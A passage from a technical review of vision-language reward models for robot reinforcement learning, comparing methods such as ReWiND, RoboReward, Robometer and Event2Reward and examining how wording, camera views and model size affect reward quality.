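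The model is small. Two frozen networks encode the images and the instruction, and a transformer trained on top of them outputs the score. It learned from five demonstrations of each of 20 simulated Meta-World tasks, plus about 356,000 Open X-Embodiment recordings. The team tested it on 17 new Meta-World tasks. The table shows the rank correlation between the scores and the order of frames in successful demonstrations, and between the scores and the quality of attempts (failure, near miss or success) by agents in training.

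| Version of the model | Order of frames | Quality of rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Full ReWiND | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without rewound videos | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| With the position of every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Without the Meta-World demonstrations | 0.77 | 0.18 |

Giving the model every frame's position improved the first measure but worsened the second, so a team that looked only at frame order would have chosen the worse model. The last row shows how much ReWiND depends on demonstrations from the environment where it will be used, so it is zero-shot only in that the specific task is new.

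To train policies, the team gave agents ReWiND's score at each step and a bonus for success. After 100,000 steps on eight new Meta-World tasks, these agents succeeded 79 percent of the time (an average that leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results). Agents given the score from Video-Language Critic, which was trained on the same demonstrations, reached about 40 percent, and agents given only the bonus stayed near zero. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with ReWiND's reward raised average success on five tasks from 12 to 68 percent, while Video-Language Critic's reward raised it from 8 to 10 percent.

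A person still put the objects back after each attempt and decided when the robot had succeeded. The team considered detecting success with a cut-off on ReWiND's score, but the range of scores differed too much between new tasks. ReWiND also didn't help when the starting policy confidently did the wrong task.

Rewinding a video produces only states from the original demonstration, so it can show a cup going back to the table but never a cup on its side. More data doesn't remove this limit. Some reversed videos are also physically impossible. Zhang and colleagues consider these harmless because the model won't encounter them in use, but they don't prepare it for real accidents.

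### Changing the instruction

Lee and colleagues leave the video alone and change what the robot was supposed to do. If a video shows a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove, it is a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot did move the pepper, and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". Their program produces such instructions in four steps:

1. GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, receives one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
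2. It plans alternative tasks for which the same video would deserve a 1, 2, 3 or 4 instead of a 5.
3. A small text model writes one instruction for each grade.
4. GPT-5 mini checks that the grades fit the video, and the program rejects those that don't.

The program also creates examples of unfinished tasks by cutting successful videos short and keeping the original instruction. With human-graded rollouts from RoboArena added, the training set has 45,072 examples. The team fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3-VL on these examples, leaving the part that processes images unchanged.

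The team trained the 4B model on different data mixtures and measured each version's mean absolute error (MAE) on RoboRewardBench. The first row shows the model before any reward training.

| Training data | Overall MAE | MAE on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and unaltered successes | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus changed instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus shortened videos (all data) | 0.845 | 0.806 |

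Training on the unaltered successes alone made the model much worse overall. Adding examples with changed instructions recovered most of the lost performance, but only the full mixture beat the original model.

The right-hand column calls for some caution. RoboArena's failures are real, and training on artificial failures made no difference on them. Most of the remaining test examples were made by the same process of changing instructions and cutting videos, which gives a model trained on such examples an advantage. Lee and colleagues argue instead that RoboArena covers only one type of robot and that the artificial failures let the model judge other types, and the table fits both explanations.

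In the simulation experiment behind the team's five-level scale, the learned yes-or-no reward did worst, but policies learned well from the simulator's own yes-or-no reward. The problem was therefore learning to predict success, not the yes-or-no format. One likely reason is that a mistaken "yes" is always the largest possible error, whereas a progress model that misjudges a near miss may be off by only one level.

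### Comparing rollouts

Real failures are easier to use for training if nobody has to label how much progress each one made. Liang and colleagues built Robometer on the idea that knowing which of two rollouts was better is enough. An unlabelled failure can then be paired with a success at the same task and ranked below it.

In training, Robometer receives the instruction and two videos of eight frames each. Both videos always have the same number of frames, so the model can't judge quality by length. The team adds two kinds of artificial token, which stand for no word and serve only as places to read off a result:

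- A progress token follows each frame of the first video. The model processes its input from left to right, so this token can draw on the instruction and the frames so far, but not on later ones.
- A single preference token comes at the very end, where it can draw on both videos.

Small networks turn the model's internal activations at these tokens into numbers. Each progress token yields a progress estimate and a probability of success, and the preference token yields the probability that the first video is the better one. Training minimises the sum of three losses:

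L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

The preference loss, L_pref, is the negative log of the probability the model gives to the better video. The progress loss, L_prog, compares the label with the model's predicted probabilities for ten bins covering the range from 0 to 1. When the model is used, its progress estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by those probabilities. The success loss, L_succ, treats success in each frame as a yes-or-no question, with extra weight on the rarer answer. When the first video is an unlabelled failure, the program skips the progress loss and trains only on the preference for that pair.

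Pairs come from three sources: two attempts of different quality at the same task, two videos of different tasks with the instruction for only one of them, and a demonstration with a rewound copy of it, as in ReWiND. Removing the rewound copies lowered the Kendall correlation between final scores and the quality of new rollouts from 0.64 to 0.48. Removing the pairs of different tasks lowered it to 0.56, and removing the pairs of different quality lowered it to 0.59. The rewound copies, which are artificial failures, were therefore the most useful of the three, even though the dataset was chosen partly because it contains real failures.

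That dataset has 1,059,370 trajectories. About 13 percent come from collections the team lists as mixed in quality, and nearly three quarters of those trajectories are simulated, so real robots' failures are still scarce. The successful recordings also needed correction because people often keep recording after the task is done. The team watched ten recordings from each source and set a cut-off, typically at 80 to 95 percent of the length, after which progress counts as 1. If a source's endings were too irregular, the team used it only for comparisons.

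Robometer's method and its extra data both helped. When trained only on Lee and colleagues' data, Robometer had a Kendall correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.50 and 0.47 for the 4B and 8B RoboReward models. Training on the full dataset of a million trajectories raised it to 0.64. ReWiND's small network, trained on the same dataset, scored 0.01. A large robot dataset therefore doesn't replace what a vision-language model has learned from ordinary images and text.

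### Learning from changes in progress

Several other models train on changes in progress or split the judgement into parts. VLAC, from 2025, was trained on about 300,000 human and robot trajectories to both choose and judge a robot's actions. It compares two frames and outputs a reward from −1 to 1 for how much progress was made between them. In Liang and colleagues' failure-detection test, VLAC caught 95 percent of failures but also flagged 90 percent of successes as failures.

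Robo-Dopamine, also from 2025, predicts the change in progress between two frames, called a "hop", and adds up the hops. Its training labels are based on the stages of a task rather than elapsed time, and it normally receives several camera views and a picture of the goal. It had a Kendall correlation of 0.45 on the videos where Robometer had 0.64, but it was tested without the goal picture it was designed to use.

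*Large Reward Models* trains three separate versions of Qwen3-VL, one each for progress, completion and comparisons between moments. A policy trained on the sum of the three rewards ended at 55.3 percent success, which was no better than the 55.6 percent it started from and lower than the result of training on any one of the rewards alone.

In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) go back to real failures and label particular events within them. They object to rewound videos because, as noted above, these contain no new failure states. They also object to comparing whole rollouts, because the overall outcome doesn't show which moments were good or bad. A failed rollout can include real progress, and a successful one can include a dropped object.

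They started from about 100,000 records of real robots and marked where progress stalled, fell or recovered. GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators did this independently, and a third person settled disagreements. On the 8,146 rollouts from RoboArena, the two agreed on the main type of event 88 percent of the time. Nobody had to estimate a percentage. For a cup that slips and is then picked up again, the loss at each moment in between is

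[p − min(pₐ, pᵣ) + m]²

if the bracket is positive, and 0 otherwise. Here p is the predicted progress at that moment, pₐ and pᵣ are the predictions before the slip and after the recovery, and m is a margin. Suppose pₐ is 0.60, pᵣ is 0.65 and m is 0.10. A prediction of 0.55 after the slip costs (0.55 − 0.60 + 0.10)² = 0.0025, and any prediction up to 0.50 costs nothing. Ordinary successes still have labels based on time, which fix the overall scale.

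The policy receives the environment's reward plus a shaping bonus, γp′ − p, where p and p′ are the current and next progress estimates. Because the bonus is potential-based, errors in the estimates can't change which policy is best. After 30 minutes of training on a real robot, average success on three precise insertion tasks was 60.0 percent, compared with 37.8 percent using Robometer's estimates and 23.3 percent using the environment's reward alone. On three easier tasks, the figures were 90.0, 81.7 and 66.7 percent.

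Event2Reward benefited in these tests from a newer base model and from examples of each target task, so it was not zero-shot in either sense. Nie and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison on four simulated tasks, using the same base model for all versions. Policies still learned better when the reward model's extra training came from events within a rollout than when it came from comparisons of whole rollouts.

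### Results on real robots

The table shows four experiments in which a robot practised with rewards from fine-tuned models. Each number is the percentage of 20 attempts that succeeded. The first two tasks are from Lee and colleagues, who used RoboReward 8B, and the other two from Liang and colleagues, who used RoboReward 4B.

| Task | Before practice | RoboReward | Robometer | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | Human rewards |
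|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a toy monkey onto a towel | 5 | 50 | – | 10 | 75 |
| Open a drawer | 10 | 80 | – | 45 | 90 |
| Put a bowl on the table | 20 | 55 | 85 | – | – |
| Put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 20 | 20 | 70 | – | – |

All four experiments used the same learning method, DSRL. It leaves a pretrained policy unchanged and learns to choose the noise fed into it, which determines which of its possible movements the policy produces. The rewards therefore only had to steer behaviour the robot could already produce, which is easier than teaching a task from nothing. The first two tasks took 6,000 steps each, in attempts of at most 70 steps.

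Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was also trained on robot data, so its poor results show that such training isn't enough by itself. It gave 5 out of 5 to a rollout in which the gripper missed the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. When asked to describe the first video, it wrote that the fingers closed around the handle and pulled. The error was therefore in how the model interpreted the video, and a different grading scale would not have fixed it.

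In the bowl and corn experiments, the reward model's output also determined when an attempt counted as a success, so people only had to reset the scene. This made false positives more harmful, since each one rewarded a failure and ended the attempt early. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot handled the wrong object. In the corn task, it also did so when the corn landed near the pot, which let the robot go on to the lid. Robometer's advantage thus came partly from detecting success more accurately.

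Liang and colleagues also avoided rewarding the robot for waiting. At each step of the bowl task, the reward was the progress estimate minus 1, except at success, when it was the estimate alone. A robot that stayed at an estimate of 0.9 would therefore lose 0.1 per step and could do better by finishing.

Robometer also helped with stored data. The team trained a small arm, of a type not in Robometer's training data, on a mixture of good and failed recordings. With Robometer's rewards, the arm's average success rate over two tasks was 2.4 times its rate with the best alternative reward. In another experiment, the team used Robometer to select the 100 segments most relevant to a task from recordings of a robot doing five tasks in random order. Policies trained to imitate these segments succeeded 4.5 times as often as policies trained on the next best method's selection.

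### Is robot training necessary?

TOPReward is the main challenge to this work because it reached a high value-order correlation (VOC) with an unmodified model in its developers' tests. On Liang and colleagues' videos, however, its VOC was 0.40, compared with 0.94 for Robometer. Different ways of calculating VOC may explain some of the drop, but they don't explain why TOPReward also ranked good and bad rollouts poorly on the same videos.

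The best direct comparison for policy learning comes from *Large Reward Models*, which trained the same starting policy on simulated tasks with different rewards.

| Reward | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Robometer 4B | 57.4% |
| Unmodified Qwen3-VL 8B, asked whether the task is complete | 57.6% |
| Fine-tuned progress model from the same paper | 58.9% |
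| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

TOPReward ranked last and made the policy worse. But RoboReward also made it worse, and the unmodified model, prompted with a simple question, did as well as Robometer. Even a perfect reward would have improved the policy by only about five points, and each figure comes from a single trained policy, so most of the ranking could be due to chance.

The difference between the models was clearer in the same paper's tests on real robots. Weighting recorded attempts by an unmodified Qwen3-VL's progress scores had improved results on only two of the four tasks and worsened them on the others. With the fine-tuned model's scores, all four improved: from 38.3 to 56.7 percent for putting a toy giraffe in a bowl, from 43.3 to 55.0 percent for stacking a can on a cube, from 46.7 to 61.7 percent for a drawer task, and from 8.3 to 88.3 percent for pulling out a tissue.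 The unmodified model did slightly better on the tissue task, at 95.0 percent, so fine-tuning mainly made the results more dependable.

The strongest general-purpose models have since weakened the case for robot training. GPT-6 Astra ranks whole rollouts better than Robometer, but Leng and colleagues' fine-tuned model catches mid-rollout mistakes that GPT-6 Astra misses. Robot training therefore seems to matter most for small models and for judging individual moments in a rollout.

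A robot also needs a small model to get rewards while it is moving. The fine-tuned progress model in *Large Reward Models* takes about a third of a second per response on one graphics card.

A robot-trained model is also a better starting point for further training. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer and the plain Qwen3-VL it came from on the same set of about 11,000 recordings, most of them failures. Robometer's Kendall correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.80, while the plain model reached only 0.10. Part of that gap may be because the plain model also had to learn from scratch how to turn its activations into scores.

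## How much do wording, camera view and appearance change the reward?

Anyone using a vision-language reward has to choose a sentence describing the task, a camera position and, in a simulator, how the scene looks. Each of these choices can change the score a robot gets for the same behavior.

### Describing the result or giving a command

Baumli and colleagues trained agents to open Android apps with four wordings of the goal, where [TASK] stands for the app's name:

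- Open [TASK]
- Open the [TASK] app
- Screenshot of [TASK]
- Screenshot of [TASK] on Android

The more descriptive and specific wordings worked better. "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" beat "Open [TASK]", probably because CLIP learned from captions. Someone who posts a picture of Gmail running on a phone might well caption it "screenshot of Gmail on Android". "Open Gmail" would be an odd caption for that picture, and it fits the home screen with the Gmail icon about as well.

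The reward compares the goal with competing goals, so a template they all share helps only if it widens the gap between the right app and the others. Matching phone screens more closely in general is not enough.

This result may not carry over to generative models, which are trained to follow instructions. Still, D&A includes a similar step, in which the model describes what the finished scene would look like before it scores anything.

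### The format around the question

Developers tune conversational models on text in a chat template, a fixed format in which special markers show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. TOPReward normally leaves these markers out. Chen and colleagues tested adding them, keeping the videos and the question the same. The table gives the value-order correlation (VOC) on recordings from three kinds of robot.

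| Robot | Qwen3-VL-8B, plain | Qwen3-VL-8B, chat template | Molmo2-8B, plain | Molmo2-8B, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed YAM | 0.947 | 0.269 | 0.570 | 0.408 |
| Franka | 0.943 | 0.528 | 0.696 | 0.615 |
| One-armed YAM | 0.946 | 0.703 | 0.691 | 0.546 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.500 | 0.652 | 0.523 |

One possible explanation is that a model in conversation can start its reply in many ways, such as "The statement is true", so the probability that "True" comes first depends partly on style. The drop shows that markers with no bearing on the task can reshape the whole progress curve. It doesn't mean that the reward became half as accurate, because much of TOPReward's VOC comes from the passage of time. Chen and colleagues advise rechecking the prompt and the answer word for each new model.

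The choice of frames in the prompt also matters. Liang and colleagues, whose benchmark contains 1,117 real-robot videos, asked seven general-purpose models whether progress had risen or fallen from one second to the next. The models either saw only two moments or saw the whole video in order and scored each moment. With two moments, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 36 percent of the falls, but only 33 percent of the falls it reported were real. With the whole video, it caught 24 percent, and 74 percent of its reports were real. All seven models caught fewer falls with the whole video, but a larger share of the falls they reported were real.

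Giving the model more context can also make the policy worse. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* tested Qwen3-VL-8B as a success detector on two simulated tasks. Policies learned best when the model saw five frames and answered with a single digit. They did worse when it was shown the full video, an example demonstration or only the last frame, and when it was asked for an explanation.

### Choosing the wording with demonstrations

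Demo2Reward, the method that *From Demonstrations to Rewards* introduces, automates the search for a good instruction. The model that gives the rewards, called the critic, stays frozen. A second model, the meta-critic, rewrites the instruction:

1. A person records a few successful demonstrations, three per task in simulation and ten on a real robot, and marks the frames in which the task is complete.
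2. The program cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the first frame and end at different moments. The critic judges every clip using the current instruction.
3. The meta-critic receives a labelled demonstration, the current instruction, its error rates and five clips that the critic misjudged. It proposes a new instruction.
4. The program keeps the new instruction if it scores better on the clips, and repeats the process 100 times.

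The score for an instruction is

O = TNR + 0.01 × TPR

where TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of unfinished clips that get no reward, and TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of finished clips that get one. The small weight makes false positives very costly. Removing one percentage point of them counts as much as going from recognising no successes to recognising all of them. An instruction that makes the critic always answer "no" scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search rarely recovers once it has found one. The team therefore runs the search ten times and keeps the best result.

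The table shows the critic's answers before and after the search, in percent.

| Task | Successes rewarded, before | Successes rewarded, after | Unfinished clips rewarded, before | Unfinished clips rewarded, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 100 | 68.8 | 26.1 | 0 |
| Put a round nut on a peg | 0.6 | 14.9 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0 | 41.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 33.3 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 0 |

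With the original instruction for the can, the critic often gave the reward as soon as the robot picked it up. The new instruction requires the can to sit firmly in a compartment and the gripper to have let go. For the square nut, eliminating a 1.4 percent false positive rate also eliminated most of the correct rewards, which seems a bad tradeoff.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because they come from the same demonstrations that the search used. All the unfinished clips are also early parts of successful attempts, so the search included no real failures.

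The policies' success rates are better evidence. The new instructions raised them by up to 40 percent on four simulated tasks. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the success rate after about 100 attempts was 20 percent higher than with the original instruction, and about the same as with a ground-truth reward based on the gripper's position.

Some of the instructions include details that are wrong or irrelevant to the task. The one for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout, which exists only in the simulator's graphics. Another describes a blue stick as red. A third, for closing a box, requires the box to hang clear of the table, which the task doesn't require. Policies trained with this instruction still reached success rates similar to those of policies trained with two other wordings. An instruction can therefore work for one model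 and one camera without describing the task correctly, and it may stop working if the lighting or the camera changes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* suggests using demonstrations from several cameras to reduce this risk.

### How realistic does the scene have to look?

Rocamonde and colleagues used the kneeling task to test how much their changes to the humanoid's scenery and camera mattered:

| Scenery | Camera | Success |
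|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 36% |
| More realistic | Original | 91% |
| More realistic | Changed | 100% |

The original camera moved with the humanoid, while the new one stayed in place and pointed slightly downwards. The team did not try the new camera with the original scenery, so the last nine points measure only the camera's effect with the improved scenery. The camera may matter more for other poses, since the moving camera made some of them impossible to judge.

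MountainCar also needed realistic textures. With the plain graphics, CLIP's reward peaked in roughly the right place but was too irregular along the way to guide the car. With textures and goal-baseline regularisation, the reward followed the slope of the hill.

Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that CLIP gives better rewards for scenes that look like photographs because these resemble its training data. The new graphics also matched the description "a car at the peak of a mountain" more closely, which could explain part of the gain. CLIP's rewards worked for CartPole with its ordinary graphics, which suggests that a simple enough picture doesn't have to be realistic.

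### What the camera can show

*AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) explains why the camera's position matters even when nothing blocks the view. A gripper moving towards an object crosses the image in one view, but hardly seems to move in another because it is heading straight away from the camera. A cube on top of another can also look much like a cube behind the other.

Results on RoboRewardBench suggest that conditions greatly affect reward accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5's mean absolute error ranged from 0.283 on one source dataset to 1.366 on another, and Gemini 3 Pro's ranged from 0.37 to 1.491. Lee and colleagues' own RoboReward 8B had an error of 1.394 on recordings of one two-armed robot, despite being the best model overall. The difficult recordings also differ between models. On the Berkeley RPT dataset, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of all 22 models, at 0.395,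 while GPT-5's was 1.174. But these datasets differ in robot, task and scene as well as viewpoint, so the figures don't show how much of the variation comes from the camera.

Controlled tests score the same rollout from different views. *MARVL* (2026) switched cameras at random every five steps of a successful rollout, and the unmodified vision-language reward fluctuated drastically. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) found that moving to a second camera changed ReWiND's reward by 18.5 percent, compared with 3.2 percent for its own model, DiTaR. In one rollout, zooming the camera changed ReWiND's reward by 42.2 percent and DiTaR's by 1.4 percent. Stability across views doesn't by itself make a reward useful, since a model that gave every rollout the same score would also be stable.

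Liang and colleagues tested accuracy directly. They labelled whether each camera showed enough to judge the task, then compared scores for the same moments from a sufficient view and a reduced one. Their measure, macro-F1, is the average of two F1 scores, one for detecting rises in progress and one for detecting falls. Each F1 score combines the share of reported changes that were real (precision) with the share of real changes that the model reported (recall):

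F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Always answering "rising" gives a macro-F1 of 0.474 on the whole benchmark. The table shows results for some of the models; the general-purpose ones saw the whole video in order.

| Model | Sufficient view | Reduced view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 |
| Robometer 4B | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.551 | 0.511 |
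| GPT-6 Luna | 0.466 | 0.337 |

Of the 26 models tested, 24 did worse with the reduced view. In 22 other videos, the camera showed none of the task. When given two moments from these videos to compare, six of the seven general-purpose models still reported rising progress in 55 to 99 percent of cases. When given the whole video, they produced nearly constant scores. A constant score is more sensible, but it could also mean that the robot had done nothing.

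Studies have reached different results on wrist cameras, which sit on the robot's arm and point at its gripper. *SOLE-R1* (2026) trained policies on ten simple Meta-World tasks with GPT-5 and Gemini as reward models. The policies did best when the models received only images from an external camera, and worse with the wrist camera or both cameras together. The gripper often fills the wrist camera's image or hides the object. *ROVER* (2025) found that every method it tested estimated progress best from the wrist camera, probably because the arm sometimes blocked the fixed cameras. The two studies used different tasks and measures, but both explanations involve a blocked view, so the best camera probably depends on the task and on where the fixed camera is placed.

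### Combining several cameras

Averaging scores from several cameras can give a worse reward than using the best camera alone. Tu and colleagues tested Robometer on a simulated cube-lifting task with five cameras. The correlation for the best camera alone was 0.788. Averaging its scores with those from the worst camera lowered the correlation to 0.434, and averaging all five gave 0.501. A poor view adds errors, and a plain average gives its scores as much weight as those from a good view.

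AnyviewMeter instead puts the frames from both cameras into one sequence, so the model can combine them before scoring. It also gives the model the camera's viewing direction for each part of the image. When fine-tuned separately on each of four simulated tasks, it had 41 to 69 percent lower error than averaging the scores of a fine-tuned single-camera model. Most of its improvement over a simpler joint model came from letting information pass both ways between the two views, and the viewing directions added a little more.

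On a real arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera, AnyviewMeter's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.103 for averaged scores. The real recordings contained no failures, and Tu and colleagues have not yet trained a policy with the scores. The method also needs calibrated cameras, so their positions and optical properties must be measured.

General-purpose models can also benefit from combining camera views, but this depends on the prompt. In Liang and colleagues' tests with three cameras, combining the views raised GPT-6.1 Sol's macro-F1 for comparing two moments from 0.635 to 0.727, better than a majority vote over the three cameras scored separately. When the models received whole videos, the majority vote was better for all four models tested.

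The order of the cameras can also matter. Seven specialised reward models treat one camera as the main view, and switching which camera that was changed their answers more often than rerunning the same input did.

### What to check before training

Before running the reward model, a person can look at the exact frames it will receive, at the same resolution, and try to tell successes from near misses. If the person can't, a better prompt is unlikely to help. In a simulator, it is also worth removing goal markers such as the green dot, unless they will be there when the robot does the task.

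The next step is to score a few dozen labelled rollouts, including failures, from the camera that will be used in training. Scoring the same input twice shows how much the score varies by chance. One can then reword the instruction, change the prompt format or move the camera, one at a time, and compare each effect with the gap between the scores of successes and failures. Suppose successes average 0.80 and near misses 0.65. If rewording the instruction typically changes scores by 0.02, the wording hardly matters. If a small camera movement shifts some rollouts' scores by 0.20 and leaves others alone, it can rank near misses above successes. Shifting every score by 0.20 would preserve the ranking but still cause errors in a success detector with a fixed threshold.

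The best of 100 instructions will look good partly by luck, so anyone who tries many wordings should test the winner on rollouts that weren't used to choose it. The prompt, frame selection and camera should then stay the same during training. If one of them has to change, the earlier test results no longer apply.

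## Do larger models give better rewards?

Early evidence from CLIP clearly indicated that larger models give better rewards. Rocamonde and colleagues trained the simulated humanoid to kneel with rewards from four CLIP models of different sizes. The success rate was 0 percent with the three smaller models and 100 percent with the largest, ViT-bigG-14. The EPIC distance, which here measures how well a model's scores separate kneeling from other poses, improved much more gradually. It fell almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size reduced it by about the same amount.

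The comparison covered only one task, with two training runs per model, and the four models differed in more than size. OpenAI trained the smallest. The other three come from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP that used a different dataset, and the larger models also took more computing power to train.

### How a gradual improvement can produce a jump

A learning algorithm looks for the behaviour with the highest reward. If one wrong pose scores higher than kneeling, the best policy is to hold that pose, even if kneeling scores far above all the others. The table shows this with invented similarity scores for four models. The EPIC distances assume that the three poses are equally common in the test images.

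| Model | Kneeling | Standing | Crouching | EPIC distance | Highest-scoring pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.215 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.71 | Crouching |
| B | 0.225 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.62 | Crouching |
| C | 0.235 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.54 | Crouching |
| D | 0.245 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.46 | Kneeling |

The EPIC distance improves by about the same amount at each step, but the best policy changes only once, from crouching with C to kneeling with D. The real score distributions fit this explanation, since the scores for kneeling and non-kneeling images moved further apart as the models got larger.

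The definition of success could also create a jump, though it probably isn't the main reason here. An episode counted as a success only if the humanoid knelt for at least 50 of the 100 steps, so a policy that improved from 0 to 40 steps would still score 0 percent. But the raw labels for the two largest models also differed starkly. Rocamonde and colleagues point out that the smooth trend in reward quality made it hard to predict when the agent would start to succeed.

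Baumli and colleagues found a similar trend in their simulated house, using CLIP models with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they compared the models' yes-or-no rewards with the true rewards on stored rollouts, larger models had a better combination of precision and recall. Agents trained on the larger models' rewards also earned more true reward on held-out goals.

The team did not report a sudden jump, but its agents practised many goals, and averaging over them could hide jumps that happen at different model sizes for different goals. The comparison also mixed two designs of image network, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

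### Generative models of different sizes

Lee and colleagues tested 22 models on RoboRewardBench, which offers the best comparison of sizes within a model family. The table shows the models' mean absolute error (MAE), where lower is better. Google and OpenAI don't publish their models' sizes, so the table orders the Gemini and GPT-5 models by product tier.

| Family | MAE, from smallest to largest model |
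|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B: 1.607; 7B: 1.172; 32B: 1.137; 72B: 0.991 |
| Qwen3-VL | 4B: 1.032; 8B: 0.892; 30B: 0.903 |
| Llama 4 | Scout: 1.485; Maverick: 1.271 |
| Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite: 0.990; Flash: 0.943; Pro: 0.902 |
| Gemini 3 (previews) | Flash: 0.917; Pro: 0.851 |
| GPT-5 | nano: 1.295; mini: 0.691; full model: 0.811 |

Larger models usually did better, but the gains were uneven. Going from 3 to 7 billion parameters helped Qwen2.5-VL far more than going from 7 to 32 billion. The 30B version of Qwen3-VL was no better than the 8B version. The 30B version uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so its total size is somewhat misleading.

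GPT-5 mini's lead over GPT-5 is the clearest exception. GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage because it helped create and check many of the test examples, and the people verifying the grades saw its reasoning. But it also did better than GPT-5 on the RoboArena rollouts, which people had scored.

Size helps less consistently on RoboArena, where Gemini 3 Flash had a lower error than Gemini 3 Pro (1.058 against 1.234) and Qwen3-VL 8B had a lower error than the 30B version (0.847 against 0.993). The advantage of larger models on the full benchmark may therefore depend partly on its artificially created failures.

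Chen and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen3-VL using TOPReward, which uses the probability the model gives to the word "True" as the reward. ManiRewardBench is their own set of robot recordings.

| Measure | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Value-order correlation (VOC), Open X-Embodiment | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| VOC, ManiRewardBench | 0.942 | 0.864 |
| Progress error, Open X-Embodiment (lower is better) | 0.163 | 0.191 |
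| Progress error, ManiRewardBench (lower is better) | 0.126 | 0.194 |
| Average weight on the correct instruction | 0.420 | 0.376 |
| Chance that a success scores above a failure | 93.9% | 96.5% |

The larger model has four times as many parameters but was better on only two of the six measures. Its small gain in telling success from failure probably matters most for reinforcement learning, since VOC can be high just because scores rise with time. Memmel and colleagues later found that TOPReward tended to get worse at ranking rollouts as the underlying model became more capable, though it is unclear why.

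Other ways of prompting have benefited more from stronger models. Memmel and colleagues tested D&A, which describes the video before scoring it, with 28 models from four families. They used price per token as a rough measure of capability, though price also depends on the hardware and on what the developer chooses to charge. The more expensive models in each family generally ranked rollouts better with D&A. GVL, which shuffles the frames, improved much more slowly as price rose.

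Liang and colleagues tested the three Claude 5.5 models on their real-robot videos, which allows a cleaner comparison of product tiers. The first row below shows how well final scores ranked the rollouts (Kendall correlation), and the other two show how well the models detected losses of progress (F1).

| Test | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking finished rollouts | 0.332 | 0.559 | 0.646 |
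| Detecting lost progress, whole video | 0.122 | 0.184 | 0.354 |
| Detecting lost progress, two moments | 0.221 | 0.206 | 0.294 |

Opus did best on every row. Haiku was slightly better than Sonnet at detecting losses from two moments, so even here the middle tier didn't always beat the lowest one.

### Size, training and output format

New models usually differ from older ones in more than size, and the other differences can matter more. Qwen3-VL 8B had a lower error on RoboRewardBench than Qwen2.5-VL 72B, an older model nine times as large. Moving from Qwen2.5-VL 7B to Qwen3-VL 8B cut the error by 0.280, twice as much as moving from Qwen3-VL 4B to 8B did. The two families differ in both training and design, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from better data.

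The Gemini models show a similar pattern, with a large improvement between generations but almost no difference between Flash and Pro. With a plain prompt, Memmel and colleagues measured a ranking score of 0.280 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.278 for the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro scored 0.499 and 0.515.

Longer reasoning doesn't seem to explain the gains from D&A. When the team lowered the reasoning setting from medium to low, three of the four Gemini models did better with D&A, and 3.5 Flash overtook 3.1 Pro.

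Newer generations are also not always better. On RoboRewardBench, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had errors of 0.901 and 0.887, both worse than GPT-5's 0.811. GPT-5.5 then reduced the error to 0.66. Some of the progress in commercial models may also come from training for robotics, since Google advertises Gemini 4 Argon as a value function for robots.

The method used to get a score from a model can matter more than the model's size. On Open X-Embodiment, switching Qwen3-VL 8B from GVL to TOPReward raised its VOC by 0.656, though part of that gain reflects only the passage of time in the video. Moving to the 32B model added just 0.016.

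Training on robot data can also make up for a model's smaller size. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the 4B version of Qwen3-VL, and it then had a lower error than the unmodified 8B and 30B versions. The fine-tuned 8B version did better still, so size continued to help after fine-tuning. *PROGRESSLM* also reports substantial gains from fine-tuning a 7B model to estimate progress. This shows that the training can work at 7B, but not that a larger model would necessarily do better than a smaller one.

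Other robot-trained models improved little with size in the tests by Liang and colleagues. The table shows their macro-F1 for judging whether progress was rising or falling. RynnValue predicts how many seconds remain until the task is complete.

| Model series | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| VLAC | 2B: 0.352 | 8B: 0.374 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 3B: 0.384 | 8B: 0.411 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (preview) | 4B: 0.483 | 8B: 0.476 |
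| RynnValue | 4B: 0.509 | 8B: 0.511 |

One likely reason is that models of both sizes learn from much the same labels. If the training data rarely shows a robot putting the right object in the wrong place, a larger model also has few examples of this mistake to learn from.

### Was the 2023 forecast right?

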